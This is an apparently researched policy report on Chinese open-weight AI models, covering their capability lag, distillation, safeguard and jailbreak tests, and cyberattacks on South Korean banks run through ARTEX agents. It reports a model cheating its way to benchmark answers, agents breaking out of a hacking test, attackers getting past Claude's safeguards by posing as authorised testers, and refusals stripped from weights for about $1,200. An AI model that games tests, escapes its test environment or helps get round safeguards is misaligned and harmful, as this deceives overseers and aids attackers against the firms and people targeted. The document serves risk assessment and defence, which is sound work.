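A developer can choose the tests that suit its model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results, included some that are not public, and estimated the gap at eight months. Claims about GLM-5.2 from its developer, Z.ai, were also stronger than outside test results. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its abilities as an agent as rivalling those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2, 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

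Scores on the same test also vary with how testers run and mark it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench in early July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave the same model 24% later that month. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3* (2026), describes a test with 41 tasks, the same number as ExploitBench. Z.ai pooled everything the model achieved on a task across three revisions, which tends to produce a higher score than counting each revision separately. Cheating can also raise scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular caught the model getting some of its correct answers this way.

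The measured gap also depends on which ability is tested. In an analysis of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI warned against confusing the discovery of flaws with the development of exploits, and GLM-5.3's results show how different the two can be. Gaps also tend to be larger on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's single-skill tasks and nearly seven on the simulated network. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because it cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task.

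CAISI and AISI switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare developers' achievements, but a malicious customer of a closed service would have to get past those filters. An open model some months behind may therefore already be the most useful one available to that customer.

On the tests least open to selection and memorisation, the Chinese models of spring and early summer 2026 were roughly six to eight months behind overall. In cyber, where most of the later testing took place, four to seven months is a better estimate.

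### What could shorten or lengthen the lag?

A developer that is behind can save time through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This takes fewer resources than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The House committees say that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

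How much distillation contributes is disputed. An April 2026 White House memorandum held that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly on cyber ones, since the Claude outputs it learned from may have mostly covered other subjects.

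That explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but Z.ai found a way to improve hacking ability that doesn't require learning from a stronger model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A computer can check whether an attack worked, so the model can learn from its own successes and failures. If American companies stopped distillation, Chinese progress would therefore probably slow more in general knowledge than in hacking. Distillation is also a poor way to take the lead, because it requires someone else to have a stronger model.

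Computing power is the Chinese developers' greatest handicap. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, and that the amount added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, and with fixed shares, China would need about 26 months to add as much per quarter as the United States does today. The lag in capability is far shorter, so Chinese companies must be making up most of the difference in other ways. Besides distillation, they could be using more efficient methods, renting computing power abroad or concentrating their chips on fewer models. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that American export controls cover.

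Prices are some evidence of efficiency. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the House committees found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with state support, so their prices may reflect subsidy as much as engineering. Better algorithms help a follower most when they spread through papers, open code or staff who change jobs, but they widen the gap when the leader keeps them secret. A company with more chips can also try more ideas.

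Testers measure the lag by comparing release dates, which can mislead when companies hold back finished models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company releases an equally capable one in September. The measured lag is two months, though the American company had the capability at least eight months before the Chinese release. Axios reported in August that some American companies were slowing releases over security risks. If that continues, the published lag could shrink even if Chinese development doesn't speed up.

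The recent trend is unclear. AISI put the cyber gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and said in December that it had "broadly held" since. For general ability, Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, and its figure for 2026 is four. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, suggests that the general lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation.

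### The time a lag gives defenders

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During that time, defenders can use the leading models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how much of it they can use:

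time to spare = capability lag − wait for access to the leading model − time to find, repair and install

Anthropic tried to create such a head start with Mythos Preview. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected defenders access from April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months later. Four months is enough time to repair ordinary software that updates itself, if its maintainers can keep up with the reports. It is much too short for equipment that nobody can update remotely, such as an old industrial controller that has to wait for a planned shutdown. Defences against biological attack, such as new vaccines or better ventilation in buildings, can take years.

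Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because a fix published before users receive it shows where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six consecutive versions of Firefox came out. It built a working attack on all six, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Both browsers update weekly, so a model that needs two days can finish an attack before users get the update. The months that defenders gained from the original capability lag don't help with a newly revealed flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then shipping them faster.

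The buffer also depends on the leader telling people what its model can do. If a company keeps both the model and its test results secret, no one outside the company will use those months to prepare. If the leading model were open-weight, defenders' only buffer would be any delay its developer chose before publishing the weights.

### Could a Chinese developer take the lead?

Chinese models have already come first on some measures. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored higher on CyberGym than Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 overtook Fable 5 on a leaderboard for web page design (Udinmwen, 2026, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*). A general lead is much harder to achieve, but a lead in one skill can matter a great deal if the skill is dangerous.

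Jie Tang forecast that there would be a Chinese equivalent to Mythos by the end of 2026. Moonshot fulfilled that forecast, at least in cyber, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks. But neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and OpenAI's Astra models had already beaten Zero Energy by then.

The midpoint of AISI's range for the lag fell from 8 months for 2025 open models to 5.5 months for those of spring 2026, a drop of 2.5 months in about a year. If that pace continued, the lag would reach zero around the middle of 2028. This projection is fragile because it rests on two wide ranges in a single field. AISI's newest result shows no further narrowing, and Epoch AI's general estimates of the lag have risen.

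The main reason to put the odds higher is the possibility of surprises, rather than that trend. A Chinese company could find a much more efficient training method and keep it secret. Someone could steal an American model's weights, which would make up for years of disadvantage in computing power. An accident or a law might also stop American developers for longer than the lag while Chinese companies continued. Training a model through practice on tasks that a computer can mark, as Z.ai did, suits a company that cannot rely on a stronger model to learn from.

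However, the seven-to-one American advantage in computing power and the American models that outsiders have not seen make a Chinese lead less likely. If AI does more and more AI research, companies with more chips can do more of it, and the Chinese lag could grow quickly. A general Chinese lead in the next year or two therefore looks unlikely, but a lead in a particular dangerous skill is quite possible.

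### What a Chinese leader would face

A Chinese company that took the lead would probably encounter its first new danger before releasing anything, as OpenAI did in July when its agents broke out of a hacking test. Z.ai trains its models on similar tasks. So far, Chinese developers have been able to read about American accidents before their own models could cause the same ones, but a company in the lead would not have that warning.

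Attacks on well-defended networks would probably come next, since Chinese developers have visibly invested in hacking and models can improve at it through practice. Automated AI research is the more serious possibility, because it could extend the lead. The shortage of chips might help limit this danger, since a company with less computing power could run fewer experiments. Its systems would probably improve more slowly, giving rivals and governments more time to react.

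If a Chinese model took the lead, the gaps in testing would matter more than they do now. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI filled part of the gap by downloading the weights and testing the model itself, and reported three weeks after the model's release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the service. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so the assessment could in principle have informed its decision to do so, but the institutes had managed only a selective set of cyber tests.

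Late testing by outsiders can partly replace early testing by the developer when a model is behind the frontier, because testers have usually learned what to look for from a stronger closed model. They would have no such guide for a model that took the lead. AISI might need to build harder networks to find the model's limits, as it did with Zero Energy. Its comparisons of open and closed models cover only cyber, and CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A Chinese developer in the lead would need its own tests of whether the model helps with weapons, how its agents behave when they detect no monitoring, and whether staff can still shut them down, and it would need the results before giving the model wide access to the company's computers.

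It is uncertain whether a Chinese developer that took the lead would publish its model's weights. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committees, and free models have won Chinese developers users they could not easily have reached otherwise. Recent practice also points towards publication. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Z.ai's guardrails as temporary, unlike the permanent restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable hacking models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, a month after releasing the model.

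But these are the choices of companies that are behind. Giving a model away is a good strategy for a company whose customers could buy a better one elsewhere. The owner of the world's best model could charge for it, and some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. The government would also have reason to object to an open release, since it would give everyone, including the American military, the country's most valuable AI system. Beijing is reportedly interested in limiting overseas access, and DeepSeek's new policy calls for stricter review before it releases its strongest models.

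If a Chinese company took a large and obvious lead, it seems somewhat more likely to keep the model secret than to publish it. Publication seems more likely if the lead were narrow or confined to one skill, which is also the easiest kind of lead to miss. A company could publish a model that was ordinary in most respects but the best in the world at breaking into computers, and learn this only when outsiders tested it.

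## Do the safeguards on Chinese open models stop misuse?

The safeguards mostly do not stop misuse. The leading Chinese open models refuse most requests that state a malicious purpose, but outside testers got help with similar work by leaving the purpose out or using simple tricks. Much of this weakness comes from the models being downloadable. In one broad comparison, a French developer's models did worse than any Chinese company's.

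### Open malice and ordinary-looking tasks

The first Chinese models CAISI tested were DeepSeek's, in September 2025. Two months later, it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship, but not for whether the model would help with an attack. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 examined that question closely.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with hacking. The requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences, and each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The testers made the requests plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. For each model they tested, they chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of the requests with or without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended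 to make its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved differently when nothing in the request signalled bad intent. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, each of which required it to build an attack on a known browser flaw over as many as 300 messages. Ten is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in separate tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

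It is debatable whether a model should refuse such tasks at all. Security teams build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in because American models refused to help. A model that refuses all exploit work hinders some defenders as well as some attackers. SaferAI's result shows that GLM-5.2 does nothing to hinder attackers on these tasks, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 strikes the right balance between stopping attackers and helping defenders.

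Z.ai's safeguards are harder to defend in biology. CAISI asked several models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Here too, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. SaferAI's tasks included dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, and GLM-5.2 refused none of those either.

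UK AISI and CAISI reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in their tests. They did not compare its refusals with those of American models, which they ran with the filters off. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so the testers probably used a hosted copy. If Moonshot's own filters were running on that copy, they did not stop the attempts.

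### When someone tries to get past a refusal

A model that refuses direct requests can still be vulnerable to attempts to get past its safeguards. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the three methods the researchers used to get past its refusals worked between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain.

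None of the methods needed much skill, and each took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a model left confused by a jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, so any filters the company ran there also failed.

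Safeguards on other models also fail, though usually less easily. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, whereas FAR.AI's methods succeeded almost every time.

Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, while trying to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorised security tests. Six weeks later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose the attacks, so the comparison with its own models deserves some suspicion,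 but the rates for GLM-5.3 are easier to believe because anyone with the weights can check them.

Anthropic's figures and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 come from different attacks on different models, so the contrast between them does not prove that Z.ai's safeguards got worse. CAISI sent its requests as single messages and used jailbreaks already in circulation, which a developer can train against. A developer can reasonably conclude that passing a test with public jailbreaks gives little assurance about the next technique someone tries.

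### What a refusal test leaves out

Refusal tests measure how often a model complies, and sometimes how much relevant detail it gives. They don't usually check whether the answers are correct, and CAISI didn't check this for its biology questions. A model that answered all ten questions with useless instructions would therefore look more dangerous than one that refused nine and answered the tenth correctly, even if only the second could help anyone. The uplift a model provides depends on its knowledge and the user's other resources, as well as on whether it complies.

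A model can also achieve a high refusal rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Its safety index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives the refusals more weight. For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the scoring clearer, but it excludes much of the range between openly criminal requests and ordinary security work, and GLM-5.2 did worst in that range.

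How the models are set up for testing matters as much as the questions they are asked. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public receives them, with the providers' filters running, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no added filters. Artificial Analysis does much the same, reasoning that a motivated attacker would approach the models this way.

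That comparison is a fair test of which model is easier to misuse, but it is weak evidence about which developer trained its model more carefully, because a filter may have blocked questions that the American model would have answered without the filter. Part of the gap on CAISI's biology questions would probably disappear if OpenAI or Anthropic published the weights of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 and CAISI tested those, but nobody has measured how much.

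Chinese companies' own services may also be safer than the downloaded models. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's service, and warns that results there might differ, especially for safeguards. That warning is reasonable for Z.ai, but FAR.AI's results give less reason to think DeepSeek's service is safer.

The largest gap in CAISI's tests is that they don't cover people who alter the model. CAISI acknowledges that all of its tests left the trained-in refusals in place, so they measure only how easy misuse is through prompting. But according to the AI Security Institute, someone who has the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, puts the cost of removing that model's refusals at about $1,200. Axios reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified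 or used the model once the weights were public.

A refusal rate therefore mostly measures how the model responds to casual misuse, when someone with a harmful aim uses it unaltered. It has little bearing on a group with some technical skill and a modest budget, which could alter the model. Even an unskilled person could use an altered copy if someone else shared it.

### How models from other countries compare

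All of this applies to open models from any country. Finding out whether Chinese developers do worse requires comparing them with American and European companies on the same questions, preferably using models that are also open.

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They tested 18 models from nine companies on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They did not count answers to the original questions, which the models may have seen in training. They changed the wording, tone or framing of each request, asked the model to reconsider, and placed the request inside a simulated workplace task with documents and pressure to finish. The table shows the models' overall scores and their scores in two of the four risk categories. Higher scores are safer.

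| Company | Overall | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 85.7 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 82.4 | 67.9 |
| xAI | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.2 |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Google | 50.9 | 60.9 | 52.3 |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Meta | 33.9 | 37.5 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 29.2 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | 17.9 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

The Chinese companies are spread across the table. Z.ai is level with xAI and ahead of Google, Alibaba is just behind Google, and DeepSeek is near Meta. Mistral is far below all of them, and its weapons score is less than a third of DeepSeek's.

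There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. The company scores combine different models, so they do not separate open models from closed ones. One model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies, marked many of the answers, although the two models agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other. In a blind check, only 83% of the rewritten requests still tested the same harm as the original.

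Averages also make models look safer than they are. Suppose a model scores 90 on three versions of a request and 10 on a fourth. Its average is 70, but an attacker needs only the fourth version. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

*aiXamine* (2026) allows a more direct comparison between open models because it includes two from OpenAI. It scored each model's resistance to three families of jailbreak, one of which adapts to the model's replies.

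| Model | Weights | Overall resistance | Resistance to the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | Open | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | Open | 99 | 98 |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 98 | 96 |
| OpenAI's 120B model | Open | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 90 | 75 |
| OpenAI's 20B model | Open | 88 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Closed | 70 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 52 | 11 |

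An open model can evidently resist jailbreaks as well as a closed one, at least while its weights are unmodified. OpenAI's larger open model did slightly better than GPT-5, and Alibaba's did best. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek can do now, but FAR.AI's results suggest that V4 Pro was no better at resisting jailbreaks.

Alibaba's scores are near-perfect, but it ranks in the middle of the broader index, most likely because the tests measure different things. Resisting familiar kinds of jailbreak is a narrower skill than recognising a harmful request among many office documents. FAR.AI found that DeepSeek's model could refuse every direct request and still fail against almost every attack, so it isn't safe to assume that Qwen would resist an attack tailored to it.

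The order is similar among smaller, older models, but the evidence is weak. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests designed for Indian languages and culture, Google's Gemma 2 and the Indian model Sarvam-M each resisted 80% of jailbreak attempts spread over several messages. Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 each resisted 60%, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 resisted 40%. These scores are all multiples of 20%, so there may have been as few as five attempts per model.

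One comparison suggests a national difference. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) measured how often a jailbreak overcame models' initial refusals of political prompts. In English, it overcame 75% of the Chinese models' refusals and 41% of the American models'. But the American figures ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81% for GPT-4o, so the gap between American companies was larger than the gap between the national averages. Political refusals are also weak evidence about refusals on weapons, because developers have different reasons for wanting each to hold.

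Safeguards on closed models fail too, though developers can still fix them. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which differences remain

The lack of server-side filters and the ease of removing refusals would affect any open model of equal ability, including an American one. These two weaknesses probably account for most of the difference in practical misuse risk between GLM-5.3 and a closed model such as Mythos 5.

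DeepSeek's refusals are weak even compared with those of other open models. Its models rank near the bottom in every test that includes them alongside open models from elsewhere, and only Mistral's are clearly worse. OpenAI's open models refuse much more robustly, and so do Alibaba's, so the problem looks more like one company's practice than a national one. Z.ai is somewhere in between. Its models refuse openly malicious requests reasonably well and do better on biology than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but they have allowed exploit work almost without limit.

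Developers also still differ in what they check before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss open model whose developers tested how much it would help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks, compared with a shallow web search. The tests included release candidates with their refusals removed. This is the right test for an open model because it measures what an attacker could get once the refusals are gone. Two Swiss cyber-defence organisations also tested the model's hacking ability, and the project's security team judged that none of the findings increased risk. Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, a far more capable model. But Apertus is an unusually careful project, and Mistral's low scores show that European developers do not generally set a higher standard.

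Capability is what makes the Chinese models stand out. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard combine a model's safety score, *s*, with its capability score, *c*:

combined score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user sets *w* between 0, which counts only behaviour, and 1, which counts only capability. In an invented example with *w* at 0.5, a weak model with a safety score of 18 and a capability score of 20 gets a combined score of about 38. A stronger model with a safety score of 32 and a capability score of 60 gets about 36, so it counts as slightly riskier even though it refuses more. The choice of *w* is a matter of judgement, but capability should count, because Mistral's poor refusals add less danger than similar refusals would in the most capable open models, which come from China.

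Better refusals in those models would still be worthwhile, because they cost little and would stop some impulsive or unskilled people. If DeepSeek's refusals matched those of the best open models, a 15-minute trick would no longer work. An attacker would then have to alter the weights, which might cost close to the $1,200 reported for GLM-5.3, or find a copy that someone else had altered.

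## How much do Chinese open models help cyberattackers?

Chinese models have helped attackers, including at least one with little skill, break into many organisations quickly and cheaply. Other attackers have done much the same with closed American models. Most of the recorded harm so far has been data theft.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

The best-documented case is a series of attacks on South Korean financial firms in September and October 2026. The attacker used ARTEX, a tool whose AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and test whether they can get in. A Chinese security engineer had published its code in July, saying it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek (Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent*, 2026).

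The attacks came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, they were known to have affected at least seven firms and 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The next day, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), which identified servers behind the campaign. ARTEX's developer took down the public code on 8 October. On 14 October, regulators put the total at 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

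Yegaram Savings Bank reported that the breach affected 40,000 people and Shinhan Bank 25,000, far more than KB Kookmin Bank (119) and Hana Bank (89). The leaked records included names, contact details and national identity numbers. By 14 October regulators had found no evidence that account or card numbers had leaked, although early press reports mentioned card data and some outages. The attacker got into supporting systems used by employees and loan brokers, but not the core banking platforms.

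CrowdStrike could see which models the attacker used because the attacker had left files accessible on the servers. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run on other companies' models. In some sessions, the attacker asked for help finding places to sell stolen Korean data. *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that CrowdStrike did not say which model powered the remaining Claude Code sessions. The attacker clearly used Anthropic's software, but it is less clear how much Anthropic's models contributed.

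Nobody has confirmed who the attacker was. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that it was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Police were still considering both an individual and an organised group, and regulators had not established that the same people attacked all 16 firms. The official totals are therefore an upper limit on what this attacker achieved with these models.

### What the Chinese models added

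AI gave this relatively unskilled attacker a large uplift compared with having no AI. When asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike answered "All of it" (in Moon's *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (2026)). He added that the attacks succeeded because the systems were poorly secured. Regulators found security deficiencies, such as missing updates, at 130 of the 555 financial firms they inspected.

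The marginal risk is much smaller. ARTEX also works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, so the attacker could have used an American model instead, and the attacks did not obviously need a capability that only Chinese models have.

The Chinese models' main advantages seem to have been price and permissiveness. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) found that Chinese models were the most common in attackers' copies of ARTEX, with DeepSeek's Flash models far ahead. It attributes their popularity to their ability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails when users present the work as security testing.

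Price matters because these attacks consume a great deal of computing. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and in one intrusion by another group the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the budget for tokens and not engineering skill, according to Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*. A rough formula shows how a cheap model can then be worth more to a criminal than a better one:

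expected break-ins = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × share of attempts the model agrees to make × success rate of those attempts

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 to spend. A strong model that costs $20 per attempt, refuses half the time and succeeds in 20% of the remaining attempts would produce five break-ins. A weaker model that costs $1, never refuses and succeeds 5% of the time would produce 50. These numbers are invented, but real price differences can be even larger. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a long run cost about 70 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

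By the same formula, if a target is so well defended that the weaker model's success rate is zero, no number of cheap attempts will get the attacker in. Cheap models therefore help attackers most against the many organisations with poor security, and least against the few with very good security.

Downloadable weights may have played no direct part in the Korean case. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a company that resells access to AI services. Open weights could still have helped indirectly, since any company can host an open model, and competition between hosts keeps prices low.

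### Other recorded misuse

Later in October, CrowdStrike described a larger campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked group that has spied on governments and energy companies since 2021. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence and nuclear companies. The group ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

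Closed American models have a similar record. CrowdStrike found that four other groups active between May and August had mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models. The table compares the ARTEX campaigns with the two more skilled groups, which Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) describes in detail.

| Attacker | Models | Known results |
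|---|---|---|
| Attacker of Korean financial firms | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash; also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Up to 16 firms and about 100,000 records |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek; one unidentified commercial model | More than 200 organisations targeted, break-ins confirmed at nine |
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine healthcare |
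| Chinese-speaking group | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8; also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia |

According to Riley (2026), in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, Anthropic's September threat report described lone operators running hacking campaigns on a scale once associated with states. Anthropic's closed models have some of the best safeguards in the industry, but these have evidently not kept determined attackers out.

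It is hard to tell which kind of model attackers use more. The FBI's finding comes from attackers who chose a Chinese tool, and many of them probably read Chinese and already knew DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's four groups mostly used Claude, but four groups are far too few to represent all attackers. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Given that popularity, some of them would turn up in criminals' files even if criminals had no special preference for them.

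The public record also over-represents careless attackers. All four groups and the attacker in Korea had left their files open on web servers, and Vapor Panda's server exposed its files from time to time. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude by reviewing its own customers' activity, but nobody can review the use of a model running on an attacker's own computer. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had experimented with locally run models, though it did not say which ones. Misuse of downloaded models is therefore probably more common than the recorded cases suggest.

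States have also adopted ARTEX. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, and says it sped up work they already did. One of them, Salt Typhoon, was already skilled. American agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024 (Greig, 2026). In December, American officials said that hackers tied to China had probably used ARTEX to breach systems used by the CIA and the FBI. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was unclear how significant those breaches were. The officials did not publicly name the model the hackers used.

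These cases show wide use of AI, but they don't show how many attacks would have failed without Chinese models. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports researchers' finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating tasks to AI. Other changes over the same period could explain part of that increase. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that AI-enabled attacks had also nearly doubled in the year before February 2026, several months before ARTEX existed.

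### Would stricter refusals have stopped the Korean attacker?

If DeepSeek alone had made its models refuse more strictly, the attacker would probably have switched to another model. The attacker was already using models from at least three companies, and changing the model behind ARTEX is much easier than building a tool like it. CrowdStrike found that the four groups it studied switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards. All four also got past Claude's safeguards, often by presenting their attacks as authorised testing.

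If DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI had all tightened their refusals at once, the attacker would have had a harder time, because someone who depends on AI for almost every technical step is less able to get around a refusal or alter a model. A few such people might give up, and others would waste time and money on failed attempts. But older open models would still be available, and they may be good enough for attacks on poorly secured systems. In almost all the cases CrowdStrike studied, the four groups used older models, and they relied on familiar weaknesses that their victims could have fixed.

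Monitoring might have worked better than refusals in this case. One request to test a system can look legitimate, but thousands of requests aimed at several banks in the same week look much less so. If the attacker used a reseller, the reseller could have noticed the pattern and closed the account. If the reseller was passing requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have done the same. The attacker might then have run the model on rented computers, but that takes more skill and money than buying access.

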